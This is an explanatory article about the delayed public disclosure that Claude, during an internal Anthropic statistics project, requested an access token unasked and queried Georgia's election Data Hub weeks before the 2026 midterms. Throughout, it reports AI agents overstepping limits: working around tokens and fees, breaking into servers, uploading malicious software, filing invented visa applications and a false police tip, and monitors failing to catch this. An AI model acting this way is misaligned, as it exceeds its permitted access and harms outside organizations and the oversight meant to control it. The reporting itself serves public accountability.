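# Criticism of the Delay in Disclosing Claude's Access to Georgia Election Data

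## What Claude did on Georgia's election website and when the public learned of it

Georgia's voters learned on 25 October 2026 that the AI model Claude had pulled data from their state's election website without anyone asking it to. The midterm election was nine days away, and early voting had already begun. Critics complained that officials had known for weeks.

Claude is an AI model that the American company Anthropic develops and sells. Most people know it as a chatbot, but it can also work as an agent, opening web pages, running programs and requesting data to complete a task it is given, often with nobody approving each step. The website was the Data Hub, where the Georgia secretary of state's office publishes election data. The office, headed by Brad Raffensperger, runs the state's elections.

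Anthropic and the secretary of state's office both confirm the access, but accounts differ on whether Claude bypassed a payment barrier. The complaint about delay depends partly on the answer, because voters could fairly expect to hear that Claude had bypassed a state's access controls in election season, but officials had little to announce if it only looked up public figures.

### The statistics project

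Anthropic's staff were using Claude in-house for a statistics project that called for public data. A company spokesperson told the news site Axios that during the project, "without being asked to, the model requested a token to query a dashboard". The dashboard held information that normally requires a fee. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) published this account in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* on the evening of 25 October.

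A dashboard is a web page that shows figures from a database in tables and charts. An access token is a digital pass that a website issues and then checks before answering a request for data. Many sites give one to every visitor's browser without the visitor noticing, while others reserve them for people who have registered or paid. The quoted remarks from the company and the state don't make clear which kind Georgia's site used, and much of the later argument depends on this.

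A report that Anthropic had published two weeks earlier, on 9 October, probably gives further detail about the incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described cases from testing and internal work in which Claude had done things that nobody intended, including a group of cases concerning data "gated by a token or a fee". It named none of the organizations involved. In one case, a researcher had used Claude Mythos 5, a model introduced in June 2026, on a statistics project that needed public data from an agency's website. In *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, published in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Wickert and Groves (2026) wrote that Anthropic "appeared to reference the Georgia incident" in the report.

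That identification is a good inference, since the project, the token and the fee all match, but it is not certain, and neither is anything that follows from it. EconoTimes' *Claude's Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026), a short secondhand summary of the same case, reports that the model came across old instructions on the web for requesting a token, then queried the database without paying the usual fee. If this was Georgia, the model got its token by requesting it in a way that had been publicly described, and the summary doesn't mention a stolen password.

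On 25 October, Curi and Isenstadt first wrote in Axios that Claude had accessed the data "in a training run". The phrase was still there at 6:28 pm Eastern time, but by 6:50 pm they had changed it to "while on an internal statistics project". Neither version carries a correction note. In a training run, a company alters the model itself, typically by having it attempt large numbers of tasks automatically and reinforcing what works, whereas an employee on an internal project uses the model much as a customer would. The later wording has better support, because the story had included the spokesperson's remark about a statistics project from the start, a few lines below the phrase it contradicted.

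Wickert and Groves noted on 26 October that officials had not said when the access happened. They mentioned the June debut of Mythos 5, but this helps only a little in dating the access. A company's researchers can work with a model before its release, and the June date is irrelevant if the Georgia case involved a different model. The only firm limit is that the access happened no later than 8 October, when Anthropic told the state about it.

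### What the model took

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal-Constitution that Claude had "pulled only aggregate counts". These are totals derived from voter data, such as the number of registered voters in a county. They don't include records about individual voters, such as names and addresses.

Reporters disagree on whether the totals were of votes or voters. Curi and Isenstadt wrote of "aggregate vote counts", whereas Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) uses "aggregate voter counts" in its text but refers to vote counts in its headline. Anthropic's description fits voters better. The spokesperson said the counts could be derived from voter data that the state sells, and a list of voters may show who cast a ballot but never whom they voted for. Georgia has not cleared this up. The secretary of state's office did not specify in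 its first statement which public data the model had accessed, according to WSB-TV's *AI bot accessed public voter data through Georgia data hub, state says* (2026), an early report by an Atlanta television station. EconoTimes found that the Data Hub's page offers statistics on active and inactive voters for download, but found nothing there to link the query to a particular dataset.

Anthropic and the state both say that Claude never reached the voter registration system, the state's database of individual voters, which is separate from the Data Hub. Anthropic also says that Claude did not change or retrieve any voting records. Raffensperger's office says that its own investigation and a later one by Anthropic found no access to Social Security numbers or other personal information.

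These assurances come from Anthropic and the state, the two parties that a different answer would embarrass most. The one outside opinion appears in WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive voter information* (2026). Andy Green, who teaches cybersecurity at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, looked into the Data Hub and the website and said that sensitive information did not appear to be accessible there. As far as the station reported, he did not review Anthropic's logs of what the model did. His opinion is decent support for the claim that nobody could have reached private records by this route, but the narrower claim that Claude took only totals rests on the word of Anthropic and the state.

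### The dispute over the word "paywall"

Curi and Isenstadt used the word "paywall" in their headline and wrote that Claude had bypassed one "according to Georgia officials and Anthropic". Reuters reported the claim the same evening but attributed it only to a statement from Anthropic.

A day later, on 26 October, the secretary of state's office contradicted them. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), the office denied that Claude had got around any paywall and said that Anthropic had confirmed this. By the office's account, the information came from the Data Hub, which it described as public and free. Raffensperger called it "reckless and dangerous" to pretend that accessing public information is a hack.

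So reporters and officials have cited Anthropic both for the claim that Claude bypassed a paywall and for the claim that it didn't. Neither Axios nor Reuters quotes anyone at Anthropic using the word "paywall" or "bypass"; in both stories the phrase is the reporters' paraphrase. Axios doesn't quote any Georgia official on the point either. The spokesperson did tell Axios that the dashboard contained information "normally available for a fee".

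In a slightly different comment to the Journal-Constitution on 26 October, Anthropic's spokesperson said that the counts "can be derived from voter data the state makes available" for a fee. The first comment said the state charged for the information on the dashboard, while this one said the fee was for the underlying voter data, from which a buyer could work out the counts. The difference matters because someone who reads a total off a free page has not obtained the underlying data without paying for it.

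The state's denial has its own weakness, because Tech Times UK gives Anthropic's confirmation as the state related it, not in Anthropic's words. The 9 October report is also hard to reconcile with the denial. If the statistics-project case is Georgia's, Anthropic itself had classed the episode as Claude working around a restriction. That restriction could have been the token alone, since the category covers "a token or a fee", but according to EconoTimes' summary, the model also avoided a fee.

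Anthropic says it has put measures in place to block actions of this kind, while Robert Sinners, a spokesperson for the secretary of state's office, told the Journal-Constitution that there was "zero reason to make any changes" to the public website. These responses are compatible, since a company may well object to its model taking a pass without permission even if the website's owner does not mind who has one.

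The quoted evidence does not fully support the claim that Claude "bypassed a paywall", because nobody has described a payment page that it defeated. But Sinners's account, in which Claude accessed the information "just as anyone else in this country can", omits the token and the fee, and Anthropic mentioned the fee to both Axios and the Journal-Constitution. It seems safe to say that Claude used a token that nobody had told it to request, and obtained totals that Anthropic links to something the state charges for. It is not clear whether a member of the public could have seen the same totals for free, on the same day and by the ordinary route. Answering that question would settle most of the dispute, but would require the name of the dataset.

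### When officials knew and when voters knew

Raffensperger's office told WSB-TV that Anthropic first contacted it on 8 October and that the White House alerted it a day later. Both notices were private.

Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The company wrote that some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies in the US, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. A careful reader could have learned from this that Claude had worked around restrictions on government websites, but not that one of the states was Georgia.

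Anthropic itself probably knew earlier. It discovered a number of incidents in late September, and the Georgia case appears to have been among them, though this too is an inference.

By their page timestamps, at least two outlets published the story before Axios, which Reuters credited with reporting it first. WSB-TV named Georgia at 4:12 pm Eastern time on Sunday 25 October, Fox Business published *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) at 5:32 pm, and Axios followed at 6:26 pm. WSB-TV may not have been first either, because the secretary of state's office had evidently given its statement to more than one newsroom. Jordan Fuchs, the deputy secretary of state, told the station that "this was publicly available data accessed through our data hub", and Tech Times UK quotes Fuchs saying the same to CBS News Atlanta.

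The order of these stories has some bearing on who controlled the release of the news. The earliest, from WSB-TV, attributed its information to the Georgia secretary of state's office. Anthropic also identified Georgia, in comments to Fox Business. It is unclear whether the office volunteered its statement or gave it because reporters already had the story.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before the election |
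|---|---|---|
| Not published | Claude queries the Data Hub | Unknown |
| Late September (inferred) | Anthropic discovers the access | About 34 to 43 |
| 8 October | Anthropic gives the secretary of state's office private notice | 26 |
| 9 October | The White House alerts the same office; Anthropic publishes its report without naming Georgia | 25 |
| About 12 October (estimated) | Early voting begins | About 22 |
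| 25 October | First press reports name Georgia | 9 |
| 26 October | The secretary of state's office denies that Claude bypassed a paywall | 8 |
| 3 November | Election day | 0 |

The first stories naming Georgia appeared 16 days after Anthropic's report and nine days before election day. Voters learned of the case 17 days after state officials, whom Anthropic had told privately on 8 October, so the delay barely fits the complaint's description of "weeks". The time between Anthropic's discovery and its notice to the state is harder to measure. If Anthropic found the Georgia case in the last ten days of September, it told the state between 8 and 17 days later, and the public learned which state was involved between 25 and 34 days after the discovery.

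Many voters also got less than nine days' warning. More than 2.8 million Georgians voted during three weeks of early voting, a record for a midterm, according to AJC's *Georgia Election Day 2026* (2026), the Journal-Constitution's live coverage. Three weeks of voting that ended on the Friday before the election would have started on about Monday 12 October. Early voting was certainly open by 20 October, when the newspaper photographed a voter at an Atlanta library. A 12 October start would mean that the polls opened about three days after Anthropic's report, and that about two thirds of the early voting period had passed when WSB-TV published its story. The newspaper's total does not show how many of the 2.8 million had voted by that Sunday. Those who had voted did so before anyone told them about Claude and the Data Hub, though the office running their election had known for up to 17 days.

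## How Anthropic found the access, whom it told and what it published

Georgia's officials learned of the query from Anthropic, so the delay began inside the company. It is hard to say how long the delay lasted there, because the query is undated and the only date for its discovery is an approximate one from the federal government.

### The discovery in late September

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, released a statement about incidents Anthropic had just disclosed to it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force named no agency, but wrote that Anthropic had told it of "various prior incidents that it discovered in late September", involving "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

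Georgia's inclusion among those incidents is an inference, based on the Data Hub being a government system and Anthropic telling Georgia one day before it told the task force. But Anthropic could also have found the Georgia query earlier in September or in the first days of October, and either would be consistent with the statement.

Anthropic found most of the cases in a review that it began in July and then widened in steps, according to Park (2026) in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a detailed Korean summary of the company's 9 October report. The review turned up the government cases in late September. Someone who saw only the July date could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had known about the Georgia case all summer without disclosing it.

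Anthropic began its review of transcripts after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. A transcript records one session with the model, including its instructions, written reasoning and actions. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, choosing those in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and made them public on 30 July. In each, Claude had broken into real systems during what its instructions described as a simulated exercise.

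That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that was to investigate the break-ins. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known break-ins but nothing else as serious.

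The July scan left out ordinary staff use of Claude because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said the larger scan covered transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (staff who probe the models for dangerous abilities), many other evaluations, the environments in which it trains models, logs of subagents (helper copies that a model starts for part of a job) "and more". That last phrase could include staff projects, and some of the subagent logs may have come from them. But according to Park, Anthropic was still working through its records of internal use on 9 October, so the larger scan had probably left out most or all of them.

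Even a scan that included the statistics project could easily have missed the improper access. Anthropic was treating contact with the internet as the warning sign, which makes sense for a test that should run offline, but a researcher who asks Claude to collect public data wants it to go online. A reviewer would have had to pick out one improper request in a transcript full of legitimate web addresses. Anthropic was also looking for cases as serious as the break-ins, and a token request followed by a query for totals is far less serious. By Park's account, the company only afterwards started looking for milder cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites in ways nobody intended.

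Rare behavior is also less likely to show up in staff projects than in evaluations. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so behavior that occurs once in several hundred attempts has a fair chance of appearing, whereas a researcher usually needs a set of figures only once.

### What the routine monitoring covered

Besides these special searches, Anthropic routinely checks what its staff's AI agents do. Most of this is offline monitoring, in which software reads the transcripts after the work ends. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August 2026, the company already monitored its internal coding agents this way and had recently extended the system to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". A statistics project from before the extension may have gone unmonitored, unless the researcher was using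 a coding agent. A later project was probably covered, though the extension did not include all internal use.

Anthropic also had tools that could stop an action before it happened, but it said they applied to the most autonomous kinds of internal agent use. In the same post, it said it was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It is unknown whether any blocking tool was active during the statistics project, but if one was, it did not stop the token request.

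In August, Anthropic stressed a different weakness. It wrote that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, does have an appendix on monitoring internal use, which ends with a section headed "Important limitations". But the appendix belongs to a part of the report that is mostly about catastrophic harm, including harm from a model working inside the company. Monitoring designed around that danger may well overlook a model that avoids paying a fee.

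The monitors could also misjudge transcripts they did read. Anthropic tested new monitors, designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the summer's break-ins. They missed the case that worried the company most because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as a simulation. The model in that case was Claude Mythos 5, which the researcher in the statistics-project case was also using. Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier among its models in recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries.

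How Anthropic eventually found the Georgia query is unclear. It most likely did so through the review of internal-use records, since Park lists internal use among the settings in which Anthropic saw Claude get around a token or a fee. The researcher may also have noticed. If the researcher saw the token request as it happened but didn't recognize it as an incident, then somebody at Anthropic knew about the episode well before late September.

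In the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Sizov (2026) treated the long review as a sign that Anthropic knew too little in real time about what its software was doing. The criticism seems fair in the Georgia case, because the company learned of the query some time after Claude had obtained the figures.

### How long the other incidents went unnoticed

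The State Department case gives an idea of how long such a lag could be. An Anthropic model used the public form on the department's website to submit one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. An official told Curi and colleagues that the department processed none of them. If Anthropic found the applications in the last ten days of September, the May application had gone unnoticed for 113 to 152 days and the August ones for 21 to 60 days.

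Another Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. Curi and colleagues don't date the tip, so it can't be used to measure the lag.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When the affected organization knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| One visa application | May | Late September (inferred) | 8 October |
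| 19 visa applications | August | Late September (inferred) | 8 October |
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police | Not given | Late September (inferred) | By 9 October |
| Query to Georgia's Data Hub | Not given | Late September (inferred) | 8 October |

In the Georgia case, at most about four months passed before the discovery if Claude made the query after Mythos 5 came out in June. The gap may have been longer, because staff can use a model before its release. Anthropic could presumably determine the date of the query from the transcript. METR has wide access to transcripts under its agreement with the company, but its investigation concerns the four break-ins.

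Nothing suggests that Georgia's office had noticed anything before Anthropic called. A query for totals leaves little more than a line in a server's log, whereas an official who receives a visa application or a police tip might find it odd. Outsiders do sometimes notice such activity. The operator of da.gd, a free link-shortening service, reported Claude's use of it to Anthropic, which had already spotted the behavior.

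### Private notice on 8 and 9 October

Anthropic contacted Georgia and the State Department on Thursday 8 October. On Friday it contacted the task force and published its report. The company wrote that it had by then notified every agency involved, so the local bodies in the other cases should have heard too.

The notices look like part of a single coordinated release. The State Department's case and Georgia's were unrelated, yet both agencies heard on the eve of publication. If Anthropic had contacted each agency as soon as it understood that agency's case, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Anthropic may therefore have waited to notify Georgia until the whole batch was ready, although it has not confirmed this.

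There is a decent argument for taking a week or two over such disclosures. Anthropic published quickly in July, writing that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs, and explained that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the early analysis. The hurry also led to the scan that missed the January break-in.

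But that is a much stronger reason to delay a public report than a private warning. To warn Georgia, Anthropic needed to know that Claude had used a token on the state's website without permission, and roughly what it had taken. It could have sent corrections later. Anthropic has not used this argument in its quoted remarks about Georgia.

Anthropic was not slow by its own standards. It found the January break-in during August and published it on 9 September, between 9 and 39 days later. If it found the government cases in the last ten days of September, it took between 9 and 18 days to publish them, without names. The Georgia case was different because an election was approaching. If Anthropic had notified the secretary of state's office on the day of discovery, the office would have had between 12 and 21 days before early voting began on about 12 October. Instead it had about four days.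 Even with more time the office might have said nothing, but it would have had a chance to investigate and tell voters before any of them cast a ballot.

### What the 9 October report contained

Anthropic presented the report as part of an effort to publish more often on how its models behave, outside the documents released with each new model and the risk reports that appear every three to six months. It sorted the report's cases into four categories.

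In one category, Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organizations' servers. Park describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a university-hosted tool for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model extracted code from the server and then ran its calculation there through an injection flaw, which causes a site to run a visitor's input as a command. In another category, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including an invented tip on a police form about unsolved murders. In other cases, Claude used URL shorteners to get around a length limit in its page-fetching tool.

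Georgia probably belongs in the remaining category, data behind a token or a fee. That category includes at least one other case involving Mythos 5, in which the model found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map website and used it to send requests directly to the server. This apparently happened while Claude was answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. In the statistics project, by contrast, Claude was doing real work for a researcher.

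Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it finds a way around the obstacle instead of stopping. The tasks were harmless, such as searching the web or filling in forms. The statistics project fits the description well.

The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. The comparison is sound. Reading totals from a state website is far less serious than the worst break-in, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

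Whether the impact on Georgia was minimal depends on what is counted. Anthropic seems to have been thinking of what Claude did to systems and data, and by that measure its judgment is reasonable if Claude took only totals. But an election office also needs voters' trust, which depends partly on when voters hear the news and from whom. Anthropic also published its judgment only a day after telling Georgia, when the state can hardly have finished checking for itself. The task force's language, on the other hand, is too strong. "Fraudulent" is a fair word for invented visa applications, but a strange one for a query that returned totals.

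Anthropic's main announced change was to switch off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring were adequate. Two days later, the trade press article *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported this in its headline summary. The change would not have prevented the Georgia query, because the statistics project was not an evaluation and could not have been done offline. Clearer evaluation instructions would not have helped either, though Anthropic thought they might have prevented some of the other failures.

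Two of the measures in Park's summary would also apply to staff use: alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend, and classifiers, which are programs that screen what a model does. Sizov noted that Anthropic considered its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as web search and computer use, which a data-gathering project needs. The mitigations that Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned to Curi and Isenstadt may go further, but in the quoted remarks the spokesperson didn't describe them or say when they took effect.

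### Why Anthropic named no one

Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the organizations' names "to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems, and at their request". It gave the same reasons for leaving out details of each case.

The concern about vulnerabilities was reasonable on 9 October. Security researchers commonly keep quiet about a flaw until the system's owner has had time to fix it, and Georgia had had one day. If the statistics-project case is Georgia's, anyone who knew which website was involved could have looked for the same old instructions, requested a token and avoided the fee.

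By 26 October the concern looked much weaker. Sinners told Wickert and Groves that the secretary of state's office saw no reason to change its website. If nothing needed fixing, naming Georgia would have exposed very little. But Sinners spoke after the story broke, when the office had good reason to play it down, and it isn't clear when the office reached this view. If it did so within a few days of Anthropic's call and told the company, the security reason for silence no longer applied by mid-October.

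Anthropic also had options between naming Georgia and saying almost nothing. It could have named the agency and withheld the method, since anyone trying to repeat what Claude did would have needed to know both the website and the method. It could also have said that one of the websites belonged to a state election agency. That would have been more informative, but it would have led people to speculate about every state a few weeks before an election, so Anthropic may have been right to avoid it.

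The organizations' request for anonymity is harder to check because Anthropic attributed it to the group as a whole, so perhaps only some of them asked. In the quoted statements, neither Anthropic nor the secretary of state's office says that Georgia did. The state had about a day to ask. A source told Curi and Isenstadt that the office did not act when Trump administration officials urged it to go public sooner. That could be because the office had asked Anthropic not to name it, or because it saw nothing worth announcing.

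On 25 October, the state's confirmation came out before Anthropic's, which fits a request for anonymity slightly better. A company that had promised to keep an agency's name private would wait for the agency to speak first. This is weak evidence, though, because a company that preferred to avoid the subject would also wait.

Two of the other agencies were identified within a day. By the evening of 9 October, a State Department official had described the visa applications to Curi and colleagues, and police officials in Philadelphia had said that they received the false tip. Anthropic's decision to withhold names evidently did not stop an agency from identifying itself. News reports did not name Georgia for another 16 days.

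The task force told Anthropic on 9 October that it expected full transparency toward the public, although its own statement named no agencies either. Anthropic may have published its report before hearing this. The report's page gives a publication time of 12:09 pm Eastern, while Curi and colleagues wrote that it came out late on Friday. The page also lists a modification at 7:53 the next morning, and that version still named nobody.

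### Whether a reader could have recognized Georgia

Readers of the report had almost no chance of working out that an election agency was involved, let alone Georgia's. In the accounts of the statistics-project case by Wickert and Groves and by EconoTimes, Anthropic mentions neither voters nor elections. Many public agencies charge for data, so a fee would not have identified an election agency.

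Early coverage supports this. On 11 October Sizov wrote that Claude had got into databases without paying fees, and mentioned the Philadelphia police but not Georgia or elections. Park's overview of the token-or-fee category uses the local government's map website as its example. Wickert and Groves connected the statistics project with Georgia only after both Anthropic and the state had confirmed the access.

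The police case was much easier to recognize because it involved an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Once the Philadelphia police had spoken, anyone could match that distinctive event to the report. The report had no such detail that would have helped a reader who suspected an election office was among the agencies.

### What Anthropic said once Georgia was named

After the story broke, Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed the access and mostly stressed what Claude had not reached or changed. In the remarks that Axios and the Journal-Constitution quoted, the spokesperson did not say when Claude made the query, when Anthropic found it, why Georgia heard only on 8 October, or why Anthropic continued to withhold the state's name after its report came out. This coverage includes no explanation from the company beyond the two reasons in the report. Those reasons concern what Anthropic told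 the public and don't explain the 8 to 17 days that probably passed between the discovery and the call to Georgia, since a private call would have exposed no vulnerability and broken no request for anonymity.

In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learned about its models' behavior, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". In the quoted remarks about Georgia, the spokesperson did not mention any such criteria.

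## Why Georgia made no announcement

The Georgia secretary of state's office made no announcement about Claude for 17 days after Anthropic contacted it on 8 October, though it could have told voters at any time. Anthropic left the state's name out of its report, but neither side has suggested that the company asked the office to stay quiet. Once reporters had the story, officials explained at some length why they considered the episode harmless, but said very little about why they hadn't disclosed it.

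Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, came closest to an explanation. "We did our due diligence," he said on 26 October, according to WSB-TV, and some people thought "there's nothing there, because it was publicly available". He didn't say who these people were, but he probably meant his own staff, who had looked into the matter and seen nothing worth announcing. He could also have meant outsiders who dismissed the news when it came out, in which case his remark doesn't explain why Georgia made no announcement.

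### The state's reasoning

The officials' remarks together form an argument, though nobody laid it out in one place. It starts with the data being public, which Jordan Fuchs, Raffensperger's deputy, stressed on 25 October. WSB-TV described the Data Hub that day as a place where both people and systems can get information, so a program that visits it is using it more or less as intended.

The officials also pointed out that Claude had not broken into or changed anything. Robert Sinners, the office's spokesperson, told Wickert and Groves that there had been "no data breach, hack or unlawful or harmful tampering", and the office's statement of 26 October, which Tech Times UK summarized, denied the paywall claim. Raffensperger's "nothing there" follows easily from this view, since the office has no incident to announce if a visitor only reads public figures and changes nothing.

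Much of this holds up. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reports that Anthropic also denies the episode was a hack, and the denial has some credibility because the company had already disclosed four real break-ins by its models. The state also had a stronger argument than any its officials made, which is that programs visit public websites constantly. Search engines index them, and researchers, campaigns and data companies automatically collect figures from them. If an election office issued a press release about every such visit, people would soon stop reading its press releases.

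But a search engine's program does what its operator wants, whereas nobody had asked Claude to do this. Anthropic thought it serious enough to contact the state and put blocks in place. Because the data was public, voters' privacy didn't suffer, assuming Claude took only totals. Voters might still want to know that an AI agent had obtained a pass to their election office's website on its own initiative. Wickert and Groves mention a new Journal-Constitution survey in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported greater regulation of AI, so people's interest in the subject plainly didn't depend on a leak of anyone's records. The unsettled question of the fee also weakens the claim that the data was public.

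The office also investigated, which it would hardly have done for an ordinary visit, and it had heard about the episode from both the company responsible and the White House. This suggests that a workable rule would be for an election office to tell the public whenever a developer reports that its software acted on the office's systems without permission. The rule would cover this visit but very few others to a public website.

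Raffensperger may have felt that Anthropic had already announced it. "Anthropic said…what they said in their report," he remarked on 26 October. If he meant the 9 October report, his remark supports the inference that its statistics-project case is Georgia's, though he could have meant something the company sent his office privately. The 9 October report named no agency, so voters could not have learned about Georgia from it.

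### What the office said once reporters had the story

On the afternoon of 25 October, Fuchs confirmed the access in two sentences, and the office did not specify the data. WSB-TV reported the dates at 6:15 pm the next day, so voters learned of the access about a day before they learned that the office had known since 8 October.

In the meantime, other people's wording had begun to circulate as the state's. On the morning of 26 October the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB, in *Georgia election officials confirm AI bot accessed public voting data* (2026), attributed the claim of a bypassed paywall to the secretary of state's office. The station may have taken this from Axios. The office was denying the claim by the end of the day, but by then it was correcting reports about an incident it could have announced first.

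The station also gave the most specific description of the data. Citing Anthropic, it reported that the counts included information about voter turnout in previous elections. This is one newsroom's paraphrase, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the office could have written an announcement easily, because few voters would worry about a program that looked up old turnout totals.

On 25 October, Fuchs said in two sentences that the data was public and that Claude had not reached the registration system. The office could have said the same around 10 October, or a little later if it wanted to check first. WSB-TV reported that the office investigated before Anthropic did, but gave no dates for either investigation. The office mainly had to establish whether anyone could reach private records through the Data Hub, which probably didn't take long because the registration system is separate.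 Even after a full week of checking, it could have made an announcement on 15 October, with most of the early voting period still to come.

### The reported request from the White House

Curi and Isenstadt reported in Axios on 25 October that Trump administration officials urged the office to make the incident public sooner, and that the office did not act on their requests. They attribute both claims to a single source, described only as familiar with the matter. They don't say which officials made the requests, when they made them, or what the office replied. The word "sooner" also leaves unclear whether the office refused outright or intended to say something later.

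Part of the background is better supported. The office told WSB-TV that the White House had alerted it on 9 October, so the two were in contact, though an alert is not a request to publish. The account is also consistent with the Super Intelligence Force telling Anthropic the same day that it expected full transparency toward the public. It would be odd for the task force to demand openness from the company and not care whether the state said anything.

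The rest of the claim has no named source. Tech Times UK repeated it on 27 October and credited Axios. Raffensperger, Fuchs and Sinners neither confirmed nor denied it in the remarks that reporters published, and no named administration official backed it in the same coverage. If the claim were false, the office would have had good reason to deny it, and its officials denied other things that day, so the lack of a published denial counts slightly in the claim's favor. But reporters may not have asked, or may have left out the answer.

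The source's possible motives call for some caution. The claim would help someone in the administration by presenting the White House as the party that wanted openness, and it would help someone at Anthropic by shifting blame from the company to the state. Curi and Isenstadt drew a similar contrast at the end of their story, remarking that the administration had earlier faulted Anthropic for inadequate disclosure and that it was now "Georgia's turn". The claim still seems more likely true than not.

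If this is true, it also raises a question about the administration. The White House knew about the Georgia incident by 9 October and could have told the public itself. The task force released a statement about Anthropic's incidents that day but named no agency. Federal officials may have thought a state should speak for its own elections, which is a respectable position and one that Georgia's officials in particular would have wanted them to take.

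### Why the office might have distrusted the request

Raffensperger had unusual reason to be wary of any request from the Trump administration during an election. Donald Trump narrowly lost Georgia in 2020 and demanded that Raffensperger "find" enough votes to overturn the result. Raffensperger, also a Republican, refused, and Trump and his supporters attacked him for it. The dispute resumed on 28 January 2026, when FBI agents raided an election center in Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta. After the raid, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Raffensperger urged lawmakers to stop rehashing old claims and warned against "moving to federalize a core function of state government".

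*Challenges to 2026 Midterm Election Administration in Georgia*, a summary by the advocacy group American Oversight that is strongly critical of the administration, describes the main events. The agents in Fulton County took large quantities of 2020 voting records. In April the Justice Department obtained a grand jury subpoena for the names and contact details of people who had worked on the 2020 election there, including volunteers. A federal judge blocked the effort in July.

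The Justice Department had also sought the state's current voter data. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the department sued Georgia in December 2025 because the state had sent its registration data without voters' birthdays, driver's license numbers and Social Security numbers, which state law forbids the secretary of state to share. If Axios's source is right, federal officials were urging the office to be more open with voters less than a year after suing it for withholding those details.

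To the office, a request like that could easily have looked like a trap. *Inside Georgia's push to rebuild trust in elections after Trump's false claims* (Landers, 2026), a PBS television report of 27 October, described the Trump administration's increased efforts to challenge the integrity of elections and to control how officials run them. A state announcement that an AI model had taken data from an election website without permission would have given supporters of federal control an example to cite, though a weak one. However, no Georgia official has given this as a reason, and the office might have kept quiet under a friendlier president too.

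Raffensperger also had a reputation to protect as a defender of voters' privacy. He had taken up that role in January, when state senators introduced a resolution calling on his office to release the unredacted data. Raffensperger (2026) wrote in the Journal-Constitution that giving voters' most sensitive information to unknown entities was "not only reckless, but also explicitly illegal under Georgia law". His office made a similar case in a press release, *Secretary Raffensperger Continues Fight to Keep Georgians' Social Security Numbers from Unknown Parties* (2026). After that, it would have been awkward to announce that an outside company's AI had taken data from his website without permission, even if the data were only totals. But the office was evidently willing to make public statements about voter data when it saw an advantage in doing so.

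If the silence became known, Raffensperger's opponents could repeat an accusation they had already made. During the January dispute, Burt Jones, the state's Republican lieutenant governor, wrote that Raffensperger had chosen "deflection and denial", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). By September, election security advocates were also criticizing state officials for failing to fix a vulnerability in the voting system before November, according to PBS News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in U.S. elections* (2026). An office facing such criticism has an obvious motive to avoid another story about its computers, but it also has more to lose if someone else breaks the story.

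The administration's incentives were also mixed. Its task force was five days old on 9 October and had told AI companies to report incidents immediately, so the administration may have pressed Georgia to speak simply to apply the new policy. It may also have seen a chance to embarrass an official whom the president had attacked for years, and the request would have looked the same in either case.

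### Whether to announce a harmless incident close to an election

Politics aside, election officials can make a serious argument for keeping quiet about an event that did no damage. Many people read only the headline. If it contains the words "AI", "voter data" and "without authorization", some of them will conclude that someone hacked the election, and they won't read the sentence about aggregate counts. A denial may not help much, because officials have to repeat the word "hack" to reject it. People who already want to discredit the result can repeat the alarming part of the story and leave out the rest.

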